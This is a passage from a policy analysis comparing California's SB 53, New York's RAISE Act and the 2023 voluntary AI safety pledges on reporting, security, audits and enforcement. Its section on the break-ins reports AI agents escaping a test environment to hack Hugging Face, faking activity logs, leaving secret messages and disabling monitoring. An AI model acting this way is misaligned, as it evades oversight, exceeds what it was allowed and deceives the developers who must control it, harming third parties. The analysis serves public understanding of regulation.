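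The requirement is still looser than the red-teaming pledge because no developer has to red-team. On model weights, New York requires a fuller account than California does but no particular protection, so its rule is also looser than the pledge, which names three measures. Companies will probably publish one framework for both states, in which case readers in California would also benefit from New York's wording.

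### When the 72 hours begin

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, and it can argue that it hasn't discovered one until it finishes investigating. New York's second trigger makes that argument harder. Suppose an engineer at Alder finds on a Monday morning that a deployed model has been deleting its activity logs to hide attempts to copy itself to an outside server. Alder's safety committee meets on Friday and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. If Monday's facts were enough for a reasonable belief, the report was due on Thursday morning, before the committee met.

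The act joins the two triggers with "or", so Alder might claim that it may count from the later one, but that would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless. The state evidently reads the act differently. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the responsible office says on its website that the period runs from the determination or from knowledge of facts that reasonably support the belief.

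According to the website, the 24-hour warning about an imminent danger, which both acts require, does not replace the 72-hour report to the state in New York. SB 53 leaves this question open.

As in California, an incident report can be very short, adding to it later is optional, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The New York office may share incident reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Unlike SB 53, the act also expressly allows the office to share the summaries of risk from internal use, so a warning in a summary can reach officials who can act on it.

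These requirements are much stricter than the pledge on information sharing, but only government bodies receive the information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The industry forum described in the pledge could have warned a rival developer whose model has the same flaw, but even this exchange between states would not.

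### Stolen weights under both New York texts

Suppose again that a contractor copies the weights of Alder's best unreleased model and sells them to a criminal gang. The gang uses the model to steal $200 million from banks, and later attacks a hospital's computers, which causes a patient's death. Alder learns of each event soon after it happens.

| Event | SB 53 | June 2025 bill | Final RAISE Act |
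|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | No report | Probably a report within 72 hours | No report |
| $200 million taken from banks | No report | Stronger grounds for a report, if Alder has not made one | No report |
| Death of the patient | Report within 15 days | Stronger grounds still | Report within 72 hours |

The June bill explicitly listed theft of weights, but Alder would have had to report a theft only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Alder could have argued that an ordinary gang wants money and would direct any attacks itself, so those attacks would not count as critical harm. The state could have answered that the gang might let the model pursue a goal unsupervised, or sell the weights to someone who wanted a weapon. If Alder's own test records showed that the model could give real help with a pathogen, Alder would have had trouble arguing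 that the theft was harmless.

Under the bill, harm inflicted by another person could still count if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better security could reasonably have prevented it. Alder therefore could not have avoided responsibility just by blaming the thieves.

Under the final act, Alder does not have to report the theft until it injures or kills someone. The shorter deadline helps only after that, and only if Alder learns that its model was involved. For most of this case, the final act is no better than SB 53, and it drops the only rule in the three texts that would probably have produced an early warning.

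New York might restore some of this through rulemaking. It could try to make reporting all thefts of weights an "additional reporting" requirement. Alder would have a strong reply, that the legislature deliberately replaced a definition that covered such thefts and an office cannot reverse that choice by regulation.

### Registration, owners and fees

Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and three contacts for official questions.

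The developer must also disclose its owners. If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, it needs to name only those who own at least 50 percent, and most listed companies have no such owner. A private laboratory that went public could therefore disclose much less about its ownership to New York.

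The state must publish a list of developers that have filed. This may be the most useful part of registration, because outsiders have had to guess which companies SB 53 covers. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, whose status is unclear, will each have to decide whether to register. The act requires the state to leave contact details off the list but does not mention the developers' owners, so the state may be allowed to publish those too. Smaller frontier developers do not register and will not appear on the list.

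Registered companies pay proportionate shares of the cost of running the scheme, but the act does not specify how to calculate those shares. *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million. If that were the yearly cost and seven companies split it equally, each would pay about $1.5 million, more than the largest fine for a first violation.

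After notice and a hearing, a company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year. The Attorney General might also be able to treat the missing statement as a document the company failed to send, which could cost it up to $1 million.

None of this has an equivalent in the 2023 pledges, which had a published list of signatories but no supervisor. Registration means that the state knows whom to contact about an incident and that the companies pay for the staff who do so, though it does not by itself make a model safer.

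### Rules, penalties and employees

SB 53 leaves most future changes to California's legislature. In New York, the supervising office may adopt rules to carry out the act and may consider requiring more reports or publications. The act's examples include information after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of companies' frameworks. A rule on post-incident information could require a developer to explain how an incident happened and what the developer changed afterwards, which neither law now requires.

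The power concerns information, so the office could perhaps require Alder to publish its exact test scores, but it could not easily require Alder to run a test or hire an outside laboratory. A company might also argue that the office may "consider" new requirements but not impose them. If the office does use the power, it could bring New York closer to the pledge on public reports, which referred to the results of adversarial testing, not just summaries of them.

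The higher penalty for repeated violations changes little for the largest companies. In the earlier example of a three-week wait for an outside test, a company with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose more than a $3 million fine if the delay cut its revenue by 11 percent for those weeks. The act leaves unclear whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one. The fines are still clearly stricter than the pledges, which carried no penalty.

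New York has no equivalent of California's protection for employees who report dangers. A summary in the National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation, but neither the June bill nor the final act contains one. The pledges did not protect employees either, so New York falls short only of SB 53 on this point. Someone at Alder's New York office who reported that the company had ignored its framework would have to rely on other employment laws for protection. In California, SB 53 protects only reports to certain recipients, and New York's Attorney General is not obviously one of them.

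When Hochul signed the bill, Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, said that it "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". That is fair about reporting and supervision, but much less true of testing and the security of model weights. New York also offers employees less than California does.

### Preparations for January 2027

The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, administers the act. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance software. Existing department staff, some with experience in cybersecurity and AI, were already working on the act. Because the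 department is a financial regulator, DIGIT's staff work alongside people who are used to registering companies, charging them fees and handling confidential reports. California's emergency services office does less of this work.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register. It also reported that Illinois will start enforcing a similar law at the same time, with independent audits.

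The department has also issued guidance on summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from National Law Review, says the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the first one covers January to March 2027, companies must send it by 30 April. A company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. Without the guidance, a developer could have argued that "every three months" ran from a date it chose.

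Attorney General Letitia James is responsible for enforcing the RAISE Act in court. On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit to lead that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will also advise on other investigations that involve AI. It was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In September, James's office had urged people who work in the industry to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. California's whistleblower rules are meant to produce the same information, but the RAISE Act does not allow her to offer the same protection.

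The state has also begun to build its own capacity to test models. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which is public. Its initial funding is a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the State University of New York, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reported that Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are its interim directors. The center will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a public-private research consortium exempt from the RAISE Act's duties.

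About 80 researchers at the centre are to examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. These topics go beyond the act's catastrophic risks and include some of the harms to society that the companies promised to study in 2023. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its advice could be valuable when the state decides whether a description of biological testing is detailed enough, a question outside financial regulators' usual expertise.

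The centre is the closest thing in the act to the independent experts in the red-teaming pledge. The developers it tests do not fund it, so it has less reason than a commercial evaluator to please them. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not give it access to unreleased models. Its researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's permission to test it earlier, when the result could still affect the decision to release it.

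## The first year of SB 53 in practice

SB 53 took effect a year before New York's act, so events have already tested definitions that the two laws share. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, Broadband Breakfast reported that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought it was too soon to judge it. By November, developers had published and rewritten frameworks, AI systems from three companies had broken into other organisations' computers, and California had sued OpenAI.

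### The first frameworks

Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI dated its own 30 December, so both had one when the act took effect on 1 January. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May. OpenAI did not necessarily violate the act before then. The act defines a framework by its contents, so the company's older Preparedness Framework would have been enough if it covered all ten required matters.

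No California agency has the job of deciding whether it did. The state does not approve frameworks and, unlike New York, keeps no register of the companies that must have one. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Her remark reads more like a complaint about missing information than an accusation against any one company.

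The Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing the act supports her in one respect. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues still listed basic choices for California to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. New York's statute at least partly settles how detailed a framework should be.

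Ziosi and colleagues are sympathetic to SB 53, which they call a critical first step. Two members of the writing group now work at organisations that the report concerns, one at OES and one at Anthropic, though both finished their work on the report before moving. The move to OES suggests that the office is recruiting people who know the subject.

### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

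Anthropic's change did not break the 2023 commitments, which never specified what a company should do after a bad test result. The closest earlier promise was from Seoul in 2024, where companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below their own threshold.

It is unclear whether SB 53 ever protected the pledge. If the scaling policy is purely voluntary, as Anthropic had said, the company could drop the pledge without giving a reason. But if the policy also qualifies as a framework under the act, dropping the pledge was a material modification that Anthropic had to publish and justify within 30 days.

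Either way, the Attorney General can now hold Anthropic only to what it currently promises. The law may have encouraged companies to drop their strictest promises. A pledge to pause is precise and hard to keep, so a cautious lawyer would want it out of any document that the state can enforce. But pressure from competitors could also explain the changes, and the institute's finding does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic had argued for SB 53 by saying that, without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. The act was in force when Anthropic rewrote its policy, but it gave the state no way to object.

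### Complaints about broken frameworks

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so an outside group that spots a broken promise can do little more than publicise it and ask him to act. One public complaint reportedly accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released a model in February 2026.

Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have taken public action against a company for breaking its SB 53 framework. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), a press release from early October, describes much of his office's work on AI, including an investigation of sexual images made with xAI's Grok, legal advisories, letters to companies about children's safety, and the inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents. It does not mention such a case. The office also said it was monitoring the industry's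 compliance with California laws more broadly, so it could be examining frameworks without having announced that.

An outsider making such a complaint can compare the company's framework with its transparency report for the new model. As in the example of the imaginary developers Alder and Birch, the comparison will show a clear breach only if the framework's promise is precise.

### The break-ins

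In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It ran the models in an isolated test environment, with the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. Agents running on the models (software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

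About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or datasets.

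Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The research groups METR and Redwood Research then examined what the agents had done. Mission Local reported that, according to METR, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

That investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had responded.

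Other cases became public around the same time. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar breakout, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local wrote that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

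### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the legal research organisation LawAI, compares the attack with the act's list of critical safety incidents and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The table compares the facts that emerged later with each entry on the list.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing or disputed |
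|---|---|---|
| Access to, or copying of, a frontier model's weights | The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems | No death or injury, and no public evidence that they obtained such weights |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | The agents carried out a cyberattack on their own and evaded their developer's control | Damage nowhere near $1 billion, and no deaths or injuries |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents | No death or injury |
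| Deception of the developer | The agents faked parts of their activity logs | Whether the exemption for tests applies, and whether catastrophic risk materially increased |

The entries on model weights and loss of control both require physical injury. There are no reports that the attack physically hurt anyone, so neither applies. Apart from that requirement, the entry on loss of control describes the event almost exactly.

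The injury condition could exclude many similar events. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. If none hurt anyone, OpenAI did not have to report any of them under this entry.

**Catastrophic risk.** The attack involved two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, so the only unmet element is the scale of the harm. The state would probably fail if it argued that the risk materialised on a small scale, as in the earlier example of the pathogen that kills three people, because access to five datasets is too far below the statutory scale. The argument would be stronger if the same agents had entered a power company's control systems and someone had stopped them just before they caused harm.

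The deception entry doesn't require an injury, so it is the strongest basis for a duty to report. However, the attack has to meet all of the entry's several conditions.

First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain in July, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An agent may use every available means to solve a task without deceiving anyone. METR's finding about the faked logs makes deception much easier to argue, at least if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents.

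Second, the deception must have occurred "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading because "this behavior" refers to the deception. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it also meant to elicit false logs or an attack on a real company.

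The last condition is that the deception happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk somewhat, and an attack that does little financial harm is far less severe than one that causes mass casualties.

The state could credibly answer that hundreds of agents had acted together against a real target, and that OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the event a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". After saying this publicly, OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing that the event demonstrated no material increase in risk.

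The deception entry seems to have been open to argument by the end of August, though a court might well have sided with OpenAI on the last condition. OpenAI knew of the attack by 21 July at the latest, so a report would have been due by 5 August if it already had the relevant facts. If it discovered the faked logs only later, it could argue that the 15 days began with that discovery.

A later disclosure, from early October, may fit this entry better. OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not apply. OpenAI could still answer that disabling monitoring is disobedience rather than deception, and that catastrophic risk did not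 materially increase.

### How officials and the law's author read it

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the public evidence of deception was weaker then, though his office may have had nonpublic information. Mission Local did not report that he went through each condition of the deception entry, and his statement does not bind a court.

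The governor's office seems to share this reading. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom, in his September order, asked experts to consider updating the definition to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". In August, OpenAI requested an amendment aimed at this kind of conduct, which implies that the company does not think the current text covers it.

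Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", but he did not claim that SB 53 covers it. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished because AI keeps changing. Newsom's spokesperson responded to such criticism by saying that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

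Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is plausible, because that bill imposed duties before training and required reports to the state. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued more cautiously that the bill would have let the state begin work on mandatory audits and on an obligation to prevent loss of control. An auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, or might only have confirmed that OpenAI was following its own protocol.

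New York's June 2025 bill included in its list of incidents a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the attack, and neither required an injury. The developer would still have needed "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the dispute over the last condition would have remained. Arnold and Llerena note that New York's final act and a similar Illinois law use California's definition, so an identical attack would raise the same doubts in all three states.

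### What the 2023 pledge would have called for

OpenAI had more or less promised to run the test that went wrong. The five red-teaming areas in the 2023 commitments included cyber capabilities and the effects of letting models interact with other systems. But the companies did not promise to keep dangerous tests contained.

The pledge on information sharing covers emerging threats and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". That wording fits agents that get out of a test environment well, though the drafters probably had human users in mind. A company that took the pledge seriously would have described the problem to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum once it understood what had happened, and perhaps as early as May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity.

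That warning could have helped Anthropic and Meta, which both belong to the Forum and later disclosed breakouts of their own. Their engineers could have used a description of what went wrong at OpenAI to check their own test environments for similar weaknesses. The Forum's exchanges are private, so OpenAI may have given such a warning without the public knowing. If it did not, it did not break its pledge, which never required a company to share any particular event.

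SB 53 would not have produced this warning even if the attack had been reportable. The report would have gone to OES, and the act does not authorise OES to forward it to other developers.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures went further than a report under SB 53 would have. The company announced the attack and published a technical report alongside the independent ones. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the brief report OES requires would leave unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach.

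Under voluntary disclosure, OpenAI still controlled what the public learned. It chose which questions the outside researchers could investigate and, if the state's figures are right, kept at least 50 other incidents to itself.

### A lawsuit under older laws

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provision of the Civil Code, both much older than SB 53.

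The state claims that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran "under strict control and with constant oversight" but, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

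SB 53 has its own rule against misleading statements, but it would be harder to use here than the Unfair Competition Law. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's assurances with catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and OpenAI could rely on the exemption for honest and reasonable statements. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the state would not have to show a minimum number of deaths. The state could also ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI runs its tests. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state could try to use a violation of SB 53 as part of its case.

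The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, which could be feasible if a court treated each misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could cost the company far more than the fines.

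The suit resembles the approach that Kelley Drye outlined in 2023 for enforcing the White House commitments, in which a regulator argues that a company's public safety promises deceived people. The commitments did not promise a secure test environment, so the case depends on what OpenAI said elsewhere. Still, a state was able to bring a major case about frontier safety without a special AI statute. The court has not yet decided whether the older laws fit the case.

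The state might also have a case under SB 53's framework duty. OpenAI's framework has to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk of models getting around oversight. If OpenAI promised a specific kind of monitoring there and then failed to carry it out, the state could seek a penalty without proving that anyone was deceived or hurt. It could not seek one merely because the monitoring was ineffective, since the act does not require safeguards to work.

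ARI predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The OpenAI case largely fits that prediction. The public first learned of the attack from its victim, and the figure of more than 80 incidents came from the state's investigation rather than from a report required by SB 53. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions despite a subpoena, and that the full extent of the problem is unknown.

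### What remains confidential

The public cannot find out whether any developer has reported a critical safety incident to OES. Snow's statement shows how his office read the law, but OpenAI could have filed a report anyway as a precaution. OES may also have received reports about events that never became public.

A company's silence about incidents is weak evidence that it had none. In July, KQED named Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had not disclosed containment failures, but cautioned that they might have had some. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a breakout within days.

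The summaries of risk from internal use may contain more. A large developer on the standard three-month schedule would have sent OES about three of them by November, and one covering the summer could have discussed agents escaping from tests. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones if the law sets no minimum. The public may never see these summaries, because OES's yearly report covers only incidents.

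The first of those yearly reports, which will be anonymised, is due from 1 January 2027. If it lists no incidents for 2026, readers will not be able to tell whether developers complied with the law. Developers could lawfully report nothing in a year with dozens of escapes and no injuries, but reports could also be missing because a company wrongly decided that its model's deception did not count.

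## Proposals since August 2026 to add testing, audit and security duties

By early December 2026, California had two new laws about who may check AI models, but neither appears to require developers to have their models checked. Proposals for such a requirement were still recommendations, draft bills or requests from companies. Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315, that requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

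### OpenAI asks for changes to SB 53

OpenAI publicly requested two amendments to SB 53 on 21 August, a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the act.

The first proposed amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI, quoted by Engadget, defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The second would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

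The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but may be too narrow. Because of the word "and", an agent that crashed a hospital's computers without reading any confidential files might not count, although it could do far more harm. OpenAI's wording also calls for developers to monitor for such conduct but does not mention a duty to report it. A developer could therefore detect and stop an attack without telling anyone, unless the event also fell within SB 53's existing list of critical safety incidents.

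In its request on cybersecurity, OpenAI wants rules that protect other systems from the model, whereas the 2023 pledge on model weights protected the model from theft. Some tools serve both purposes. For example, a limit on outgoing traffic, which OpenAI's framework already describes, makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights out and for an agent to reach the internet. But the amendment would not clearly require the pledge's access limits or its programme for detecting insider threats.

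OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2025. Engadget gives the year as 2024, probably confusing the act with SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that companies complying with looser federal or international guidelines should not have to follow California's rules. The policy researcher Miles Brundage thought OpenAI's talk of harmonising rules was disingenuous and suspected that it really wanted to "make the number of bills go down".

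Brundage wrote his criticism a year before the request, so it doesn't address the request itself, but it explains why Engadget called the change "a surprising 180". There is reason to be suspicious of the change, because OpenAI needed better monitoring after July anyway, and a law requiring it would require little extra from the company while also binding its competitors. However, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI also supported the bills on independent assessments and auditing that became law in September. In the same announcement, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, which is at least consistent with its position in 2025, because a federal law could replace California's.

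### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate unopposed in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). SB 53 had faced more resistance a year earlier, though it also required more of companies.

SB 813 creates a new kind of body, the independent verification organization. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate organizations with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and choosing the methods to assess them. Working groups will help the agency identify standards. Each organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation.

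AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's office says verification organisations assess safety and risk, while auditors assess compliance with state law. This distinction is more useful than CIO Dive's description of both laws as concerned with compliance. At Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, a verification organisation might test whether a model helps with biological weapons, while an auditor might check whether Alder ran the tests it promised in its framework.

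Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which his office calls a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors. A large developer can therefore apparently still write in its SB 53 framework that it uses no outside evaluators. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes an early version of that bill, which set rules against conflicts of interest for enrolled auditors. Industry associations including TechCA opposed it.

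The two laws give "independent" a clearer meaning when a company chooses to use the word, whereas SB 53 does not define "third parties". If Alder promises in its framework that a state-designated organisation will test every new model, readers will know the tester has met certain conditions, and SB 53 makes the promise binding.

Companies have less reason to make that promise than they would have had under an early draft of SB 813. Under that draft, if a model certified by a designated body later injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This presumption does not appear in the official summary of the enacted law. Dropping it was probably wise, because a lenient certifier could have made it harder for victims to win compensation. But the law now relies on companies wanting outside checks for other reasons,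 such as reassuring customers.

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to do its work. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, sets earlier deadlines. The agency must publish criteria and application procedures for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and groundwork on the auditor registry is due by 1 December 2027.

An executive order can hurry state agencies, but making developers use these bodies would take legislation. Newsom therefore asked for advice by 16 November on whether the state should:

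- require large developers to have verification organisations on site, carrying out periodic audits;
- require independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of losses of control.

Illinois's law differs most from California's in that developers subject to its audit rule must use an outside auditor. A yearly audit still isn't the external red-teaming that companies promised in 2023. It need not take place before a release, so a company could sell a new model for months before an auditor looked at it. If an auditor only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, vague wording makes the audit easier to pass, so Birch, the imaginary developer that uses outside testers "where appropriate",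 might pass easily.

### California's November recommendations

Newsom published the advice, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with OES and four outside experts. The experts included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI.

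SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would instead set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. The recommendations bear on all four of the pledges followed here:

| 2023 pledge | SB 53 now | November recommendation |
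|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Large developers describe how they approach outside assessment | Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Large developers describe their security practices | State standards for security |
| Sharing information about risks | Frontier developers report four kinds of incident to the state within 15 days | More kinds of incident, reported within 48 hours |
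| Public reports on new models | Large developers summarise their own risk assessments | State standards for transparency, and disclosure of the computing power used to automate AI development |

Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess models continuously. They would get sufficient access to the models and send unredacted findings to state regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reported that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise, and suggested that officials might choose which organisation tests which company.

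The recommended outside testing is stricter than the 2023 pledge, which let each company choose its experts, decide what to show them and keep their findings private. Birch could no longer decide when an outside test was appropriate. But the recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, so the promise to test for bias and discrimination would still have no legal counterpart. The report argues that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

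The recommendation on **security** could restore the minimum standard that SB 53 lacks, but how well it protects model weights would depend on the standard's wording. A standard that demanded only "appropriate" protection would add little to the frameworks companies already publish. The report says the state should refer to national and international standards, so officials could borrow a scale such as RAND's security levels. They could also include the pledge's three measures in the standard, which would be the simplest way to turn the pledge into law.

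According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, one proposal would have independent bodies regularly test whether advanced models can resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The pledge and SB 53 deal poorly with the danger of a model copying its own weights.

The proposed 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be shorter than New York's 72 hours, and Al Bayan gives a limit of 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. A shorter deadline would not help with incidents that are not on the list of those that must be reported, such as the theft of Alder's weights before anyone was hurt. Newsom's September order asked about losses of control, which would cover agents escaping from a test, but did not mention stolen weights. Such a theft might remain unreported unless legislators add it to the list.

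CalMatters also lists a recommendation to protect former employees and contractors who raise concerns. The change would restore the protections for contractors that late amendments removed from SB 53.

The public might learn less from these proposals than the state would. Suppose a verification organisation examines the Alder model that fell one task short of the company's threshold for biological weapons. The organisation would give regulators the exact score, but Alder could still tell the public only that the model had not reached the threshold, unless the new transparency standards required more. Outside verification would at least make it riskier for Alder to publish a misleading summary.

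### Emergency shutdown and limits on automated research

Two of the recommendations have no counterpart in the 2023 pledges. One would let officials order a developer to halt a model. The company would be responsible first for containing it, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.

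The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would prepare for such an order with the companies that rent them computers, according to Al Bayan. Their plans would cover stopping a training run, disabling agents and cutting off access.

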